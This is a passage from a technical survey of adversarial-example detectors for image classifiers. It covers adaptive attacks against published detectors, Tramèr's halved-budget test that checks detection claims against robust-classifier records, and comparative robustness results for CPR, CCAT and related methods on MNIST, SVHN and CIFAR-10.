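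Even against an attacker unaware of the detector, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, because the designers had tested them on weaker attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against the new attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors. On MNIST, the extra "outlier" class of Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Keeping the weights secret didn't help much, because attacks on a copy trained on different data fooled the real system 98% of the time.

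When the detector is a separate network, the attacker needs a single function that covers both parts. Carlini and Wagner built one by adding an output to the classifier's $N$ classes:

$$z_{N+1}(x) = \big(z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_{i\le N} z_i(x).$$

Here $z_D$ is the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector flags the input. As long as the highest class score is positive, the new output is the largest exactly when the detector flags the input. An ordinary attack that makes this combined network choose a wrong class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector.

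Some detectors relied on a quirk of their dataset. One used the directions in which MNIST images hardly vary. It worked because clean digits almost always have blank border pixels, and attacks change those pixels. On CIFAR-10, it could not distinguish clean images from attacked ones.

The hardest detector to beat switched off random parts of the network and rejected an image if the network's answers varied. It caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge of the detector, and would have looked like a fairly good defence if they had stopped there. They traced the failure to a badly scaled objective, replaced it with the average loss over several fixed random choices of which parts to switch off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed perturbations about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

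### Later detectors and better-informed tests

By 2020, designers routinely tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known techniques to circumvent every one of the thirteen recent defences they examined, nearly all of which had passed such a test.

One of the thirteen was *GAT*, which has a separate detector for each class. Its designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. But the system uses only the detector for the class it predicts, so the attack often raised the score of a detector that wasn't used. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class at a time, made the classifier predict it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, robust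 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%. For a version that classifies by the detectors' scores, it fell from 55% to 37%, below that of plain adversarial training.

Many adaptive attacks on detectors minimize a weighted sum of two losses, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. If the detector loss has too much weight, the attack ends at an image that the detector accepts but the classifier still labels correctly. If it has too little, the attack ends at an image that the classifier confidently mislabels but the detector rejects. The right weight differs between images and may change during a single attack.

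The remedy is to work on one goal at a time. Each step follows the classifier's gradient if the classifier is still correct, and the detector's gradient if it is not. A second version also removes from each step the part along the other gradient, so that progress on one goal does not undo progress on the other.

They tried this on four published detectors, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and again setting each detector to reject 5% of clean images. The designers had reported attack success rates of at most 2%, 13%, 9% and 3%. The new attacks reached 100%, 83%, 93% and 99%, and with a budget of about 8/255 they succeeded on every image against all four. *GAT* kept some robustness at the smaller budget, probably because its designers had trained its detectors against PGD.

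### An inner and an outer search

All of these attacks search for an input that the system accepts and misclassifies. If the system should also classify small perturbations correctly, a tester needs to check whether it rejects them. To measure the robust error with rejection at $\alpha$, the tester combines an outer attack, which searches for an accepted misclassification within the full budget $\varepsilon$, with an inner attack, which searches for a rejected input within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of the clean image.

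The inner attack does not need to search for wrong answers, because any within $\alpha\varepsilon$ are also within the outer attack's range. The outer attack doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so a tester runs it once and repeats only the inner attack for each value of $\alpha$. A weak outer attack can make the whole robustness curve too high. A weak inner attack makes the curve too flat, so a system that rejects slightly perturbed images appears to classify them.

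The usual attack on a classifier, which raises the cross-entropy loss, is a poor choice for either search. For example, a ten-class system might accept an answer when its confidence is at least 0.6. One perturbed image gets a probability of 0.01 for the correct class and 0.11 for each of the others. A second gets 0.05 for the correct class and 0.90 for one wrong class. The attack selects the first image because its cross-entropy is higher (4.6 against 3.0), but the system rejects that image. The second image does harm because the system accepts the wrong answer.

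### Objectives for four kinds of detector

Chen and colleagues wrote separate objectives for each kind of detector. The attacker maximizes each expression in the table, where $j$ is a wrong class the attacker chose in advance. $T(x)$ is the point where CPR's search ends when it starts from $x$.

| Detector | Inner attack: get a rejection | Outer attack: get class $j$ accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold (including CCAT) | $-\log p_{\max}(x')$ | $\log p_j(x'')$ |
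| Reject output $a$ | $\log p_a(x')$ | $\log p_j(x'')$, with $j \ne a$ |
| Rectified confidence | $-\log A(x') - \log p_{\max}(x')$ | $\log A(x'') + \log p_j(x'')$ |
| CPR | $\log p_j(x') - \log p_j(T(x'))$, for every class $j$ | $\log p_j(x'') + \log p_j(T(x''))$ |

With a confidence threshold, the inner attack minimizes the network's confidence, and the outer attack maximizes its confidence in one wrong class. With a reject output, each attack raises the probability of its target output. With rectified confidence, the attacker also has to change $A$, the second head's estimate of whether the answer is right, lowering it in the inner attack and raising it in the outer attack.

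CPR rejects an input when the predicted class changes between $x$ and $T(x)$. The inner attack in the table therefore looks for a class that is likely at $x'$ and unlikely at $T(x')$, and the outer attack looks for a wrong class that is likely at both $x''$ and $T(x'')$. Chen and colleagues also used two simpler inner attacks. One lowers the confidence only at $x'$, on the assumption that CPR's search can easily change a low-confidence prediction. The other lowers the confidence at both $x'$ and $T(x')$. A simpler outer attack raises only $\log p_j(x'')$, as in the attack on a detector that uses a confidence threshold.

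The logarithms keep the gradient from becoming tiny when the target class has a very low probability. If that probability is one in a million, the gradient of $p_j$ with respect to the class's raw score is also about one in a million, while the gradient of $\log p_j$ is close to 1.

The maximum in $p_{\max}$ causes another difficulty. An attack that lowers confidence drives several classes towards a tie, and the top class then keeps switching. Chen and colleagues replace the highest raw score with the smooth approximation

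$$\max_i z_i \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_i e^{\tau z_i}, \qquad \tau = 100,$$

which for ten classes is never off by more than 0.023.

The outer attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the highest objective. This is safe for a confidence threshold above 1/2, because the most confident error is also the one most likely to be accepted. With CPR, it could discard a successful attack. Suppose one candidate gives its target class a confidence of 0.9 at $x''$ but only 0.3 at $T(x'')$, where another class scores higher, so CPR rejects it. A second candidate gives its target class 0.45 and 0.40, the highest score at both points. The attack would keep the first candidate because its objective is higher, even though only the second fools the system. Running CPR on every candidate would avoid this and add little computation.

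### A gradient through CPR's test

An attacker who wants to use the objectives that contain $T(x)$ has to know how $T(x)$ changes with $x$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(T(x)) = J_T(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u \ell(u)\Big|_{u = T(x)},$$

where $J_T$ is the matrix of derivatives of $T$. There is no convenient formula for $T$, which is the result of ten or twenty PGD steps. Chen and colleagues therefore replace $J_T$ with the identity matrix. They run CPR's search exactly, compute the gradient at the point where it ends, and apply that gradient to $x$ as if the two points were the same. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), suits a component whose output stays close to its input, and $T(x)$ is never farther from $x$ than the rejection radius.

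For CPR, the identity matrix is the exact derivative of $T$ almost everywhere. Each step of the search adds or subtracts a fixed amount at every pixel, depending only on the sign of the gradient there. A tiny change to $x$ normally flips none of those signs, so $T(x)$ is still $x$ plus the same constant. Clipping does not change this, because the clipping limits move with $x$.

This gradient doesn't capture the jumps that occur when a larger change to $x$ flips some signs and sends CPR's search in another direction, possibly one where it misses the boundary. An attacker would want to find such a point, but the gradient gives no information about where to look. All three attacks that include $T$ rely on this gradient.

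Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA on arbitrary non-differentiable functions, and one of their cases shows that an attacker may not need it. The detector in that case also ran an attack on its input. It rejected an image if random noise changed the prediction, or if the attack needed too many steps to change the class. Its designers had tested it with BPDA and a sum of four losses. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an input that was misclassified with very high confidence, then used a binary search along the straight line back to the original to find a point that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, with no attacks detected. This method would not work on CPR, which accepts inputs far from the boundary, but it would be useful to also test CPR with a search that needs no gradient through $T$.

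### The protocol and what each attack contributed

Chen and colleagues optimised all their attack objectives using PGD with momentum, running 200 iterations from each of five random starts and from the clean image. They ran each attack with three step sizes (0.1, 0.01 and 0.005 on MNIST, and 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 on the colour images). They also added AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks on ordinary classifiers that doesn't account for rejection, to the outer attacks on every system. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each data set and counted an image as a failure if any attack at any setting succeeded.

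The main outer attack on CPR takes a lot of computation. With nine wrong classes, three step sizes and five restarts, it makes at least 27,000 steps per CIFAR-10 image, and each step requires the ten steps of CPR's own search.

The table compares the attacks by the share of images on which CPR withstood each one, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "AT" is a base network with ordinary adversarial training. The outer attacks are scored at $\alpha = 0$, and the inner attacks are scored at $\alpha = 1$ after all the outer attacks have been run.

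| Base network | Outer: AutoAttack | Outer: confident at $x''$ | Outer: confident at $x''$ and $T(x'')$ | Inner: unsure at $x'$ | Inner: unsure at $x'$ and $T(x')$ | Inner: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AT | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.1% | 50.9% | 12.3% | 65.8% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| SVHN, AT | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 42.6% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
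| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 51.0% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, AT | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 44.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 45.9% | 51.1% | 53.1% |

The outer attack that includes $T$ was the strongest everywhere. Testing with AutoAttack instead would have overstated CPR's robustness by about 8 points on SVHN and 3 to 4 on CIFAR-10. Most of that gap comes from aiming for a confident error. Including $T$ as well gained less than a point on the colour images, and only one image in 1,000 on one CIFAR-10 network. The results do not show why. There may have been little left to gain, since the rejection radius is small on these images, or the approximate gradient may be too crude to exploit the test.

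The inner attacks are less predictable. On MNIST, the disagreement attack was the weakest of the three against one base network and by far the strongest against the other. A tester who used only that attack would have credited the first system with 65.8% at $\alpha = 1$, but the real figure is at most 12.3%.

Combining the outer attacks lowered the result by no more than a point compared with the best single attack. This is more reassuring than CARL's test, where combining six attacks exposed clearly more errors than any one of them. However, CPR's attacks are similar to one another and may fail on the same images.

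### CCAT under a stronger search

The re-evaluation of CCAT shows how much can depend on the attack's search alone. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, the later version of their paper, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) did much of what critics of earlier defences had asked for. They designed attacks that maximize confidence in a wrong class, ran seven attacks for each norm with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 iterations, and reported the worst case for each image.

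Chen and colleagues trained their own CCAT networks with the original settings. They compared their outer attack for confidence thresholds to the CCAT paper's attack, which is PGD with backtracking, run for 1,000 iterations with ten restarts. The figures are robust accuracy with detection (one minus the robust error with detection).

| Data and budget | PGD with backtracking | Stronger outer attack |
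|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

Both attacks search for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest probability, so their best possible results are the same. The 53-point gap on SVHN therefore comes entirely from how they search.

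CCAT's training probably makes the search hard. It teaches the network to give a nearly uniform output near the edge of the budget, so an attack that begins there starts on an almost flat surface, where the choice of the leading wrong class is close to arbitrary. An attack with backtracking keeps only the steps that help and may stop at a low local maximum. The stronger attack targets one wrong class per run and takes steps of three different sizes, whether or not each step helps. It also takes at least 27,000 steps per image, compared with 10,000. Chen and colleagues made all these changes at once, so their comparison doesn't show which one mattered most.

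They also did not rerun the full set of seven attacks from the CCAT paper, which might have been stronger than backtracking alone. Adding AutoAttack, which does not account for the threshold, lowered robust accuracy on SVHN at 16/255 from 9.1% to 5.5%, so their own specialized attack had missed some errors.

### A checklist for readers

These points help in judging a published evaluation of a selective classifier:

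- The attack should aim at the detector's own score, and the testers should have designed it after the defence was final. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares this final attack to a test set: anyone who changes the defence afterwards needs a new one.
- There should be both an inner and an outer attack if the designers claim that the system classifies small perturbations. An outer attack alone would have missed CCAT's habit of rejecting them.
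- The paper should state how many clean images the system rejects at the threshold used. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or worthless, depending on its false alarms.
- An image should count as lost if any attack succeeded on it. Averages for separate attacks overstate robustness.
- Further effort should change little. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps of their attack on *GAT* and used ten restarts, accuracy fell by only one more point.
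- The testers should check that perturbed images stay within the budget and report how often the attack fools the classifier by itself, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend. A high detection rate means little if the attack was weak.
- There should be results on more than MNIST, and public code. Tramèr and colleagues discovered only from the code that one team's PGD lacked the sign function.

Several patterns suggest gradient masking:

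- Robust accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows. CCAT on SVHN under the backtracking attack is an example.
- The outer attack still fails with an unlimited budget. An attacker who may change every pixel completely can submit a clean image of another class, which the system should normally accept, so nearly every attack should succeed.
- A weaker attack does better than a stronger one. Examples are a single large step that beats many small ones, or an attack on a different network that beats a direct attack.
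- Two reasonable losses give very different results. Against the detector with the faulty PGD, cross-entropy succeeded 8.5% of the time and a loss on raw scores more than 32%, where Tramèr and colleagues would expect a difference of a few points.
- An attack that accounts for the defence does no better than one that ignores it.

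## Checking a detection claim against what robust classifiers achieve

Every check so far requires running an attack well. Tramèr found one that needs only the published error rates. He proved that any selective classifier that is robust with detection at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier without a reject option that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$. The new classifier is far too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier much better than any researchers have trained, the results are probably wrong.

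### From a detector to a classifier

The new classifier uses the selective classifier $f$ as it is. For a possibly perturbed input $\hat x$, it works as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat x$. If $f$ accepts, return its class.
2. If $f$ rejects, search within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for any input $x'$ that $f$ accepts, and return the class of $x'$.
3. If $f$ rejects everything within that distance, return a random class.

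Suppose $f$ is robust with detection on a clean image $x$. It then classifies $x$ correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. An attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, to $\hat x$. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, its class is right. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. Whatever $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

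$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so the class of $x'$ is right too. The new classifier's robust error at $\varepsilon/2$ is therefore no higher than the robust error with detection of $f$ at $\varepsilon$. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as before, since it repeats every answer that $f$ gives.

The argument applies even to a system that rejects every perturbed image, however slight the change. A search around a rejected image would lead back to the accepted original and its class, so such a system doesn't avoid the hard part of the problem.

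Error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that sends each bit three times has two valid words, 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid word, and can correct one by choosing the nearest valid word. Clean images correspond to the valid words, and the search in step 2 corresponds to the correction.

The converse construction turns a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. It is a special case of the boundary-distance theorem behind CPR and, unlike the construction above, it lowers clean accuracy. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof uses a point halfway between the clean and perturbed inputs. Some metrics lack such a point, so it is safer to read the result as one about norms.

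Many known limits on robust classifiers also apply to detectors. If every classifier with a certain clean accuracy has at least 30% robust error at $\varepsilon$ on some task, then every selective classifier with that clean accuracy has at least 30% robust error with detection at $2\varepsilon$ on that task. (Tramèr's paper gives the second distance as $\varepsilon/2$, but his theorem implies $2\varepsilon$.) Proofs that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification extend to detectors in the same way, but proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not, because the classifier derived from a detector may take unlimited time.

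### The halved-budget test

To apply the theorem to a published detector, a reader can take three steps:

1. Add the false-positive rate (clean images rejected), the false-negative rate (attacked images accepted) and the classifier's error on clean images, all at the same threshold. The sum is an upper bound on the claimed robust error with detection.
2. Halve the perturbation budget, keeping the same norm.
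3. Look up the best robust accuracy of any classifier at the halved budget, and compare it with one minus the sum.

The sum counts some images twice, such as those the system both misclassifies and rejects, so the real claim may be stronger than the reader's figure suggests. A paper that reports only the area under a detector's ROC curve doesn't give enough information for the first step.

One CIFAR-10 detector in Tramèr's survey had a clean error of 5% and missed at most 19% of attacks while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. These rates add up to at most 44%, so the claim amounts to at least 56% robust accuracy with detection for perturbations up to an ℓ2 distance of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.

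Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2019) claimed 75% robust accuracy for another detector on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. They did not mention that their detector would more than double the best result in robust classification.

### Fourteen detectors, in 2022 and now

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers better than the state of the art. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The 12 include *GAT* and the "outlier" class of Grosse and colleagues, and later attacks defeated both.

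Robust classifiers have improved since then. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modified the best adversarially trained networks by replacing feature values close to their average with the average. This raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and 62.12% on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, at 4/255. The 75.28% was still the highest on the RobustBench leaderboard when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

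These records are enough to settle some of the claims, even though they are for other budgets. A network can't do better at a larger budget than at a smaller one, so a record at 8/255 is an upper bound at 10/255 for the networks on the leaderboard, and a lower bound at 4/255. The table applies this to all 16 claims (two of the detectors have claims on two data sets).

| Data and norm | Detector's claim | Halved budget | Best classifier in 2022 | Beyond today's classifiers? |
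|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 98% at 0.5 | 0.25 | 94% | Unclear |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 99% at 4.2 | 2.1 | 72% | Unclear |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 74% at 8.9 | 4.45 | 0% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 90% at 1.7 | 0.85 | 66% | Yes (at most 87.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 43% at 2.7 | 1.35 | 36% | Unclear |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 75% at 2.9 | 1.45 | 30% | Probably |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 56% at 4.0 | 2.0 | 10% | Unclear |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 96% at 4/255 | 2/255 | 85% | Yes (at most 95.2%) |
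| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66% at 8/255 | 4/255 | 79% | No |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 81% at 20/255 | 10/255 | 59% | Yes (at most 75.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80% at 26/255 | 13/255 | 44% | Yes (at most 75.3%) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 67% at 1.0 | 0.5 | 54% | Unclear |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 68% at 2/255 | 1/255 | 55% | Probably not |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30% at 2/255 | 1/255 | 55% | No |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 76% at 10/255 | 5/255 | 30% | Yes (at most about 64%) |
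| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 7% at 26/255 | 13/255 | 5% | Unclear |

Six detectors still have a claim that is clearly out of reach. Better classifiers will never help with the MNIST claim at 8.9, because that distance is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can often submit a clean image of the other digit. The 96% claim on CIFAR-10 is higher than the best clean accuracy, 95.2%, among the models that Bunzel compared for ℓ∞ attacks on that data set. Ordinary networks can have higher clean accuracy, but one that Amini and colleagues tested classified only 4.9% of images correctly at 2/255.

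The verdict on the 68% ImageNet claim has probably changed, because the record network likely exceeds 68% accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255. Its accuracy is 78.86% on clean images and 62.12% at 4/255. To fall below 68% at 1/255, it would have to lose nearly two thirds of that difference in the first quarter of the perturbation budget.

The 75% claim at ℓ2 2.9 is harder to judge. The network with the ℓ2 record has 95.49% clean accuracy and 87.28% accuracy at 0.5. Extending a straight line through those two figures gives about 72% at 1.45, which is half of 2.9. That estimate is probably too high, because accuracy can fall faster as the perturbation budget grows. A small CIFAR-10 network that Amini and colleagues attacked at 16 ℓ∞ budgets lost about 3.4 points per 1/255 at first, but about 5 points per 1/255 near 8/255. The claim is therefore probably still beyond the state of the art,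 though perhaps by much less than in 2022.

Most of the unclear cases arise because leaderboards list accuracy at one budget per norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for measuring accuracy over a range of budgets, which would also make the halved-budget test easier to apply.

### Certified detectors and classifiers

The relation holds well for certified systems. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% at 4/255. At twice those perturbation sizes, the detector had 32% at 16/255 and the best certified classifier had 33% at 8/255.

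Tramèr takes this as support for his view that, with current techniques, detection allows about twice the perturbation budget and little more. The close match is weaker evidence than it seems. Given unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget, so a slow classifier with high certified accuracy would not be surprising.

However, certificates make the converse practical. Instead of searching exactly for a change of class, the system can reject any input for which it can't certify that the class is constant within $\varepsilon/2$. SortNet, whose certified accuracy is 40.39% at 8/255, would then have at least that certified accuracy with detection at 16/255. The best joint system at that budget, which has several reject outputs, classifies only 33.75% of clean images correctly, so its certified accuracy with detection can't reach 40.39%. At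 this budget, a certified classifier with a simple rejection rule should now do better than joint training.

### How much a suspicious claim proves

A claim that fails the test could still be true, because the detector's designers may have made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing. Tramèr compares the situation to a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who distrusts a proposed proof if the same method would also prove a much stronger result that its authors don't mention.

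A detection claim is more suspicious if slow robust classifiers are not much easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr thinks they are not, because adversarial training can already classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, which suggests that the limit is data rather than computation. Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger networks and more synthetic images help, but slowly. They estimate that matching human accuracy at 8/255 would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their model predicts that accuracy would level off near 90%, which is close to their estimate of human accuracy on such images. A claim of 95% accuracy for a detector at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that is more accurate than people at 8/255.

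Those estimates are about computation during training, whereas the derived classifier spends its extra computation on each input. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites tests of image defences that also spend extra computation on each input, none of which did better than fixed networks under adaptive attack. But the paper also proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that extra computation after seeing the input can help on some specially constructed tasks where a question has many valid answers. Tramèr's premise is therefore a reasonable guess about image classifiers, but not a general law. His theorem also does not cover the paper's setting, in which the attacker may submit any input and both sides have limited computation.

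The proof needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to some realistic attacks. Suppose an attacker may alter one small patch anywhere in an image. The attacker alters a patch in one corner, and the search in step 2 then alters a patch in the opposite corner. The result differs from the original in two places that no single patch covers, so the detector's guarantee does not apply to it.

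Passing the test is only weak evidence that a detection claim is true. CCAT's apparent 38.2% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 passes, since classifiers reach about twice that at 8/255, yet it fell to 8.8% under the stronger attack of Chen and colleagues. Comparing the detector with a classifier of similar size trained on the same data makes the test stricter. The current CIFAR-10 record belongs to a very large network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and a small detector trained on the original 50,000 images should fall well short of it.

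### When the system must accept small perturbations

The test becomes stricter if the designers also claim that their system classifies small perturbations correctly. Suppose the system never accepts a wrong answer within $\varepsilon$ of a clean image and never rejects anything within $\alpha\varepsilon$. The construction then works for larger attacks, of up to $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$, with a smaller search, within $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked image.

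The search still finds an accepted input because it can move back to a distance of $\alpha\varepsilon$ from the clean image. It also stays within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image because the two distances add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. A low robust error with rejection at $\alpha$ therefore implies an equally low robust error for a classifier at $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$. The boundary-distance theorem of Chen and colleagues gives the converse at the same radius, so the two tasks are again equivalent apart from computation.

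For the small CIFAR-10 network of Amini and colleagues, the possible benefit of rejection shrinks as $\alpha$ grows, as the table shows for a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the network's accuracy under attack at the equivalent budget. An ideal boundary test built on this network would guarantee the same accuracy if the attack found every error.

| α | Equivalent budget for a classifier | Accuracy there |
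|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/255 | 68.9% |
| 0.25 | 5/255 | 64.3% |
| 0.5 | 6/255 | 59.0% |
| 1 | 8/255 | 49.1% |

If the system can reject any perturbed image without penalty ($\alpha = 0$), the guarantee is almost 20 points above the network's own accuracy at 8/255. The gain falls to about 10 points if the system has to classify everything up to half the budget ($\alpha = 0.5$), and it disappears at $\alpha = 1$. The halved-budget test should therefore multiply the budget by $(1+\alpha)/2$ instead of 1/2. Any claim above 75.28%, the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255, would then be doubtful at 16/255 with $\alpha = 0$, or at about 10.7/255 with $\alpha = 0.5$.

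## How the methods compare under adaptive attack

Chen and colleagues compared CPR with five alternatives and attacked each system with objectives written for its detector. CCAT, the three-term loss and rectified confidence train the classifier to work with its detector. The other two alternatives put a confidence threshold on a network trained with either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. All the networks were small, with LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-20 for the two colour data sets. Training used perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the colour images, and the tests also covered 0.4 and 16/255.

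### Scores on CIFAR-10

The last two columns give robust accuracy with detection, so rejecting a perturbed image is free.

| System | Clean images rejected | Accuracy on accepted clean images | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 90.6% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
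| TRADES, no rejection | 0% | 82.1% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 9.6% | 86.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 93.2% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Three-term loss | 2.1% | 88.1% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Rectified confidence | 12.1% | 89.4% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| CPR, adversarial training | 9.6% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| CPR, TRADES | 9.6% | 86.3% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

At 8/255, adversarial training with a threshold scored higher than all three jointly trained systems. It led rectified confidence by 1.2 points, the three-term loss by 3.3 and CCAT by 22.3. The threshold added only 2.4 points to the plain network's score. At 16/255 it lowered the score slightly, because it lost more images by rejecting their clean versions than it saved from misclassification.

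CPR added 9.1 points to the ordinary base network at 8/255 and 6.3 at 16/255. It rejected fewer clean images than the threshold did on the same base, so its lead did not come from rejecting more of them. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 defeated even the best system on 78% of images. At that budget, the choice of base network mattered about as much as the detector, and TRADES without rejection did better than all three jointly trained systems.

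The results on SVHN were similar. At 8/255, CPR reached 55.8% on the ordinary base and 62.0% on TRADES, while the best alternative, TRADES with a threshold, reached 52.9%. On MNIST, the systems were closer at 0.3, where CPR reached about 96% and TRADES with a threshold reached 94.0%. At 0.4, CPR kept 90.4% on the ordinary base and 86.7% on TRADES, compared with 75.5% for CCAT.

CPR's 86.7% on MNIST provides a check on its search. With a rejection radius of 0.1, a perfect search would make an attack of size 0.4 no more harmful than an attack of size 0.3 on the base classifier. The base classifier, a TRADES network, scored 89.3% under AutoAttack at 0.3, so CPR should have scored at least that. Either CPR's search missed the decision boundary for some digits, or AutoAttack overestimated the base classifier's robustness at 0.3.

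### A reject output that attackers could not trigger

The three-term loss gave a total robust loss of 0.533 on CIFAR-10 under all ten rejection losses that Chen and colleagues tried, from a step at zero to a linear ramp. As on MNIST, the inner attack caused almost no rejections beyond the images that already counted as failures. Under the linear ramp, three more rejections out of 1,000 images would have been enough to change the third decimal place of the total robust loss.

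This is a good result for a user who dislikes rejections, but it also means that the reject output did very little. The network behaved like an ordinary classifier. It classified 86.3% of all clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84.8% for plain adversarial training, but was about one percentage point less robust. On SVHN, the gain in clean accuracy and the loss of robustness were much larger, with 96.6% clean accuracy and only 33.8% robust accuracy.

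The training set-up may explain some of this, because Chen and colleagues split each batch in two and used only one half for the term that requires the right class under attack. They trained with PGD instead of interval bounds, so their result is evidence about the loss function but does not test the certified systems that Sheikholeslami and colleagues built with that loss.

### Where CPR loses

CPR had the lowest total robust loss on CIFAR-10 under every rejection loss tested. On MNIST, the best method depended on how heavily the user penalizes rejecting large perturbations. The table gives total robust losses at a budget of 0.3.

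| System on MNIST | Step at 0.1 | Ramp, t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no rejection | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.065 |
| Three-term loss | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.089 | 0.131 | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| CPR, TRADES | 0.042 | 0.292 | 0.130 | 0.078 | 0.058 |

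Chen and colleagues say CPR leads except under the squared ramp ($t = 2$), but their supplementary results show that CPR also loses to TRADES with a threshold when $t$ is 1 or 3. CPR wins only once the penalty falls as steeply as it does at $t = 4$.

The cause is forced rejection. At the full budget of 0.3, attacks defeated CPR on 99.6% of digits when every rejection counted as an error. Accepted errors and rejected clean digits account for only 4.2 points of this, so an attacker could force the system to reject about 95% of digits. Without the reject option, the same network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under AutoAttack. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering would therefore do much better against CPR.

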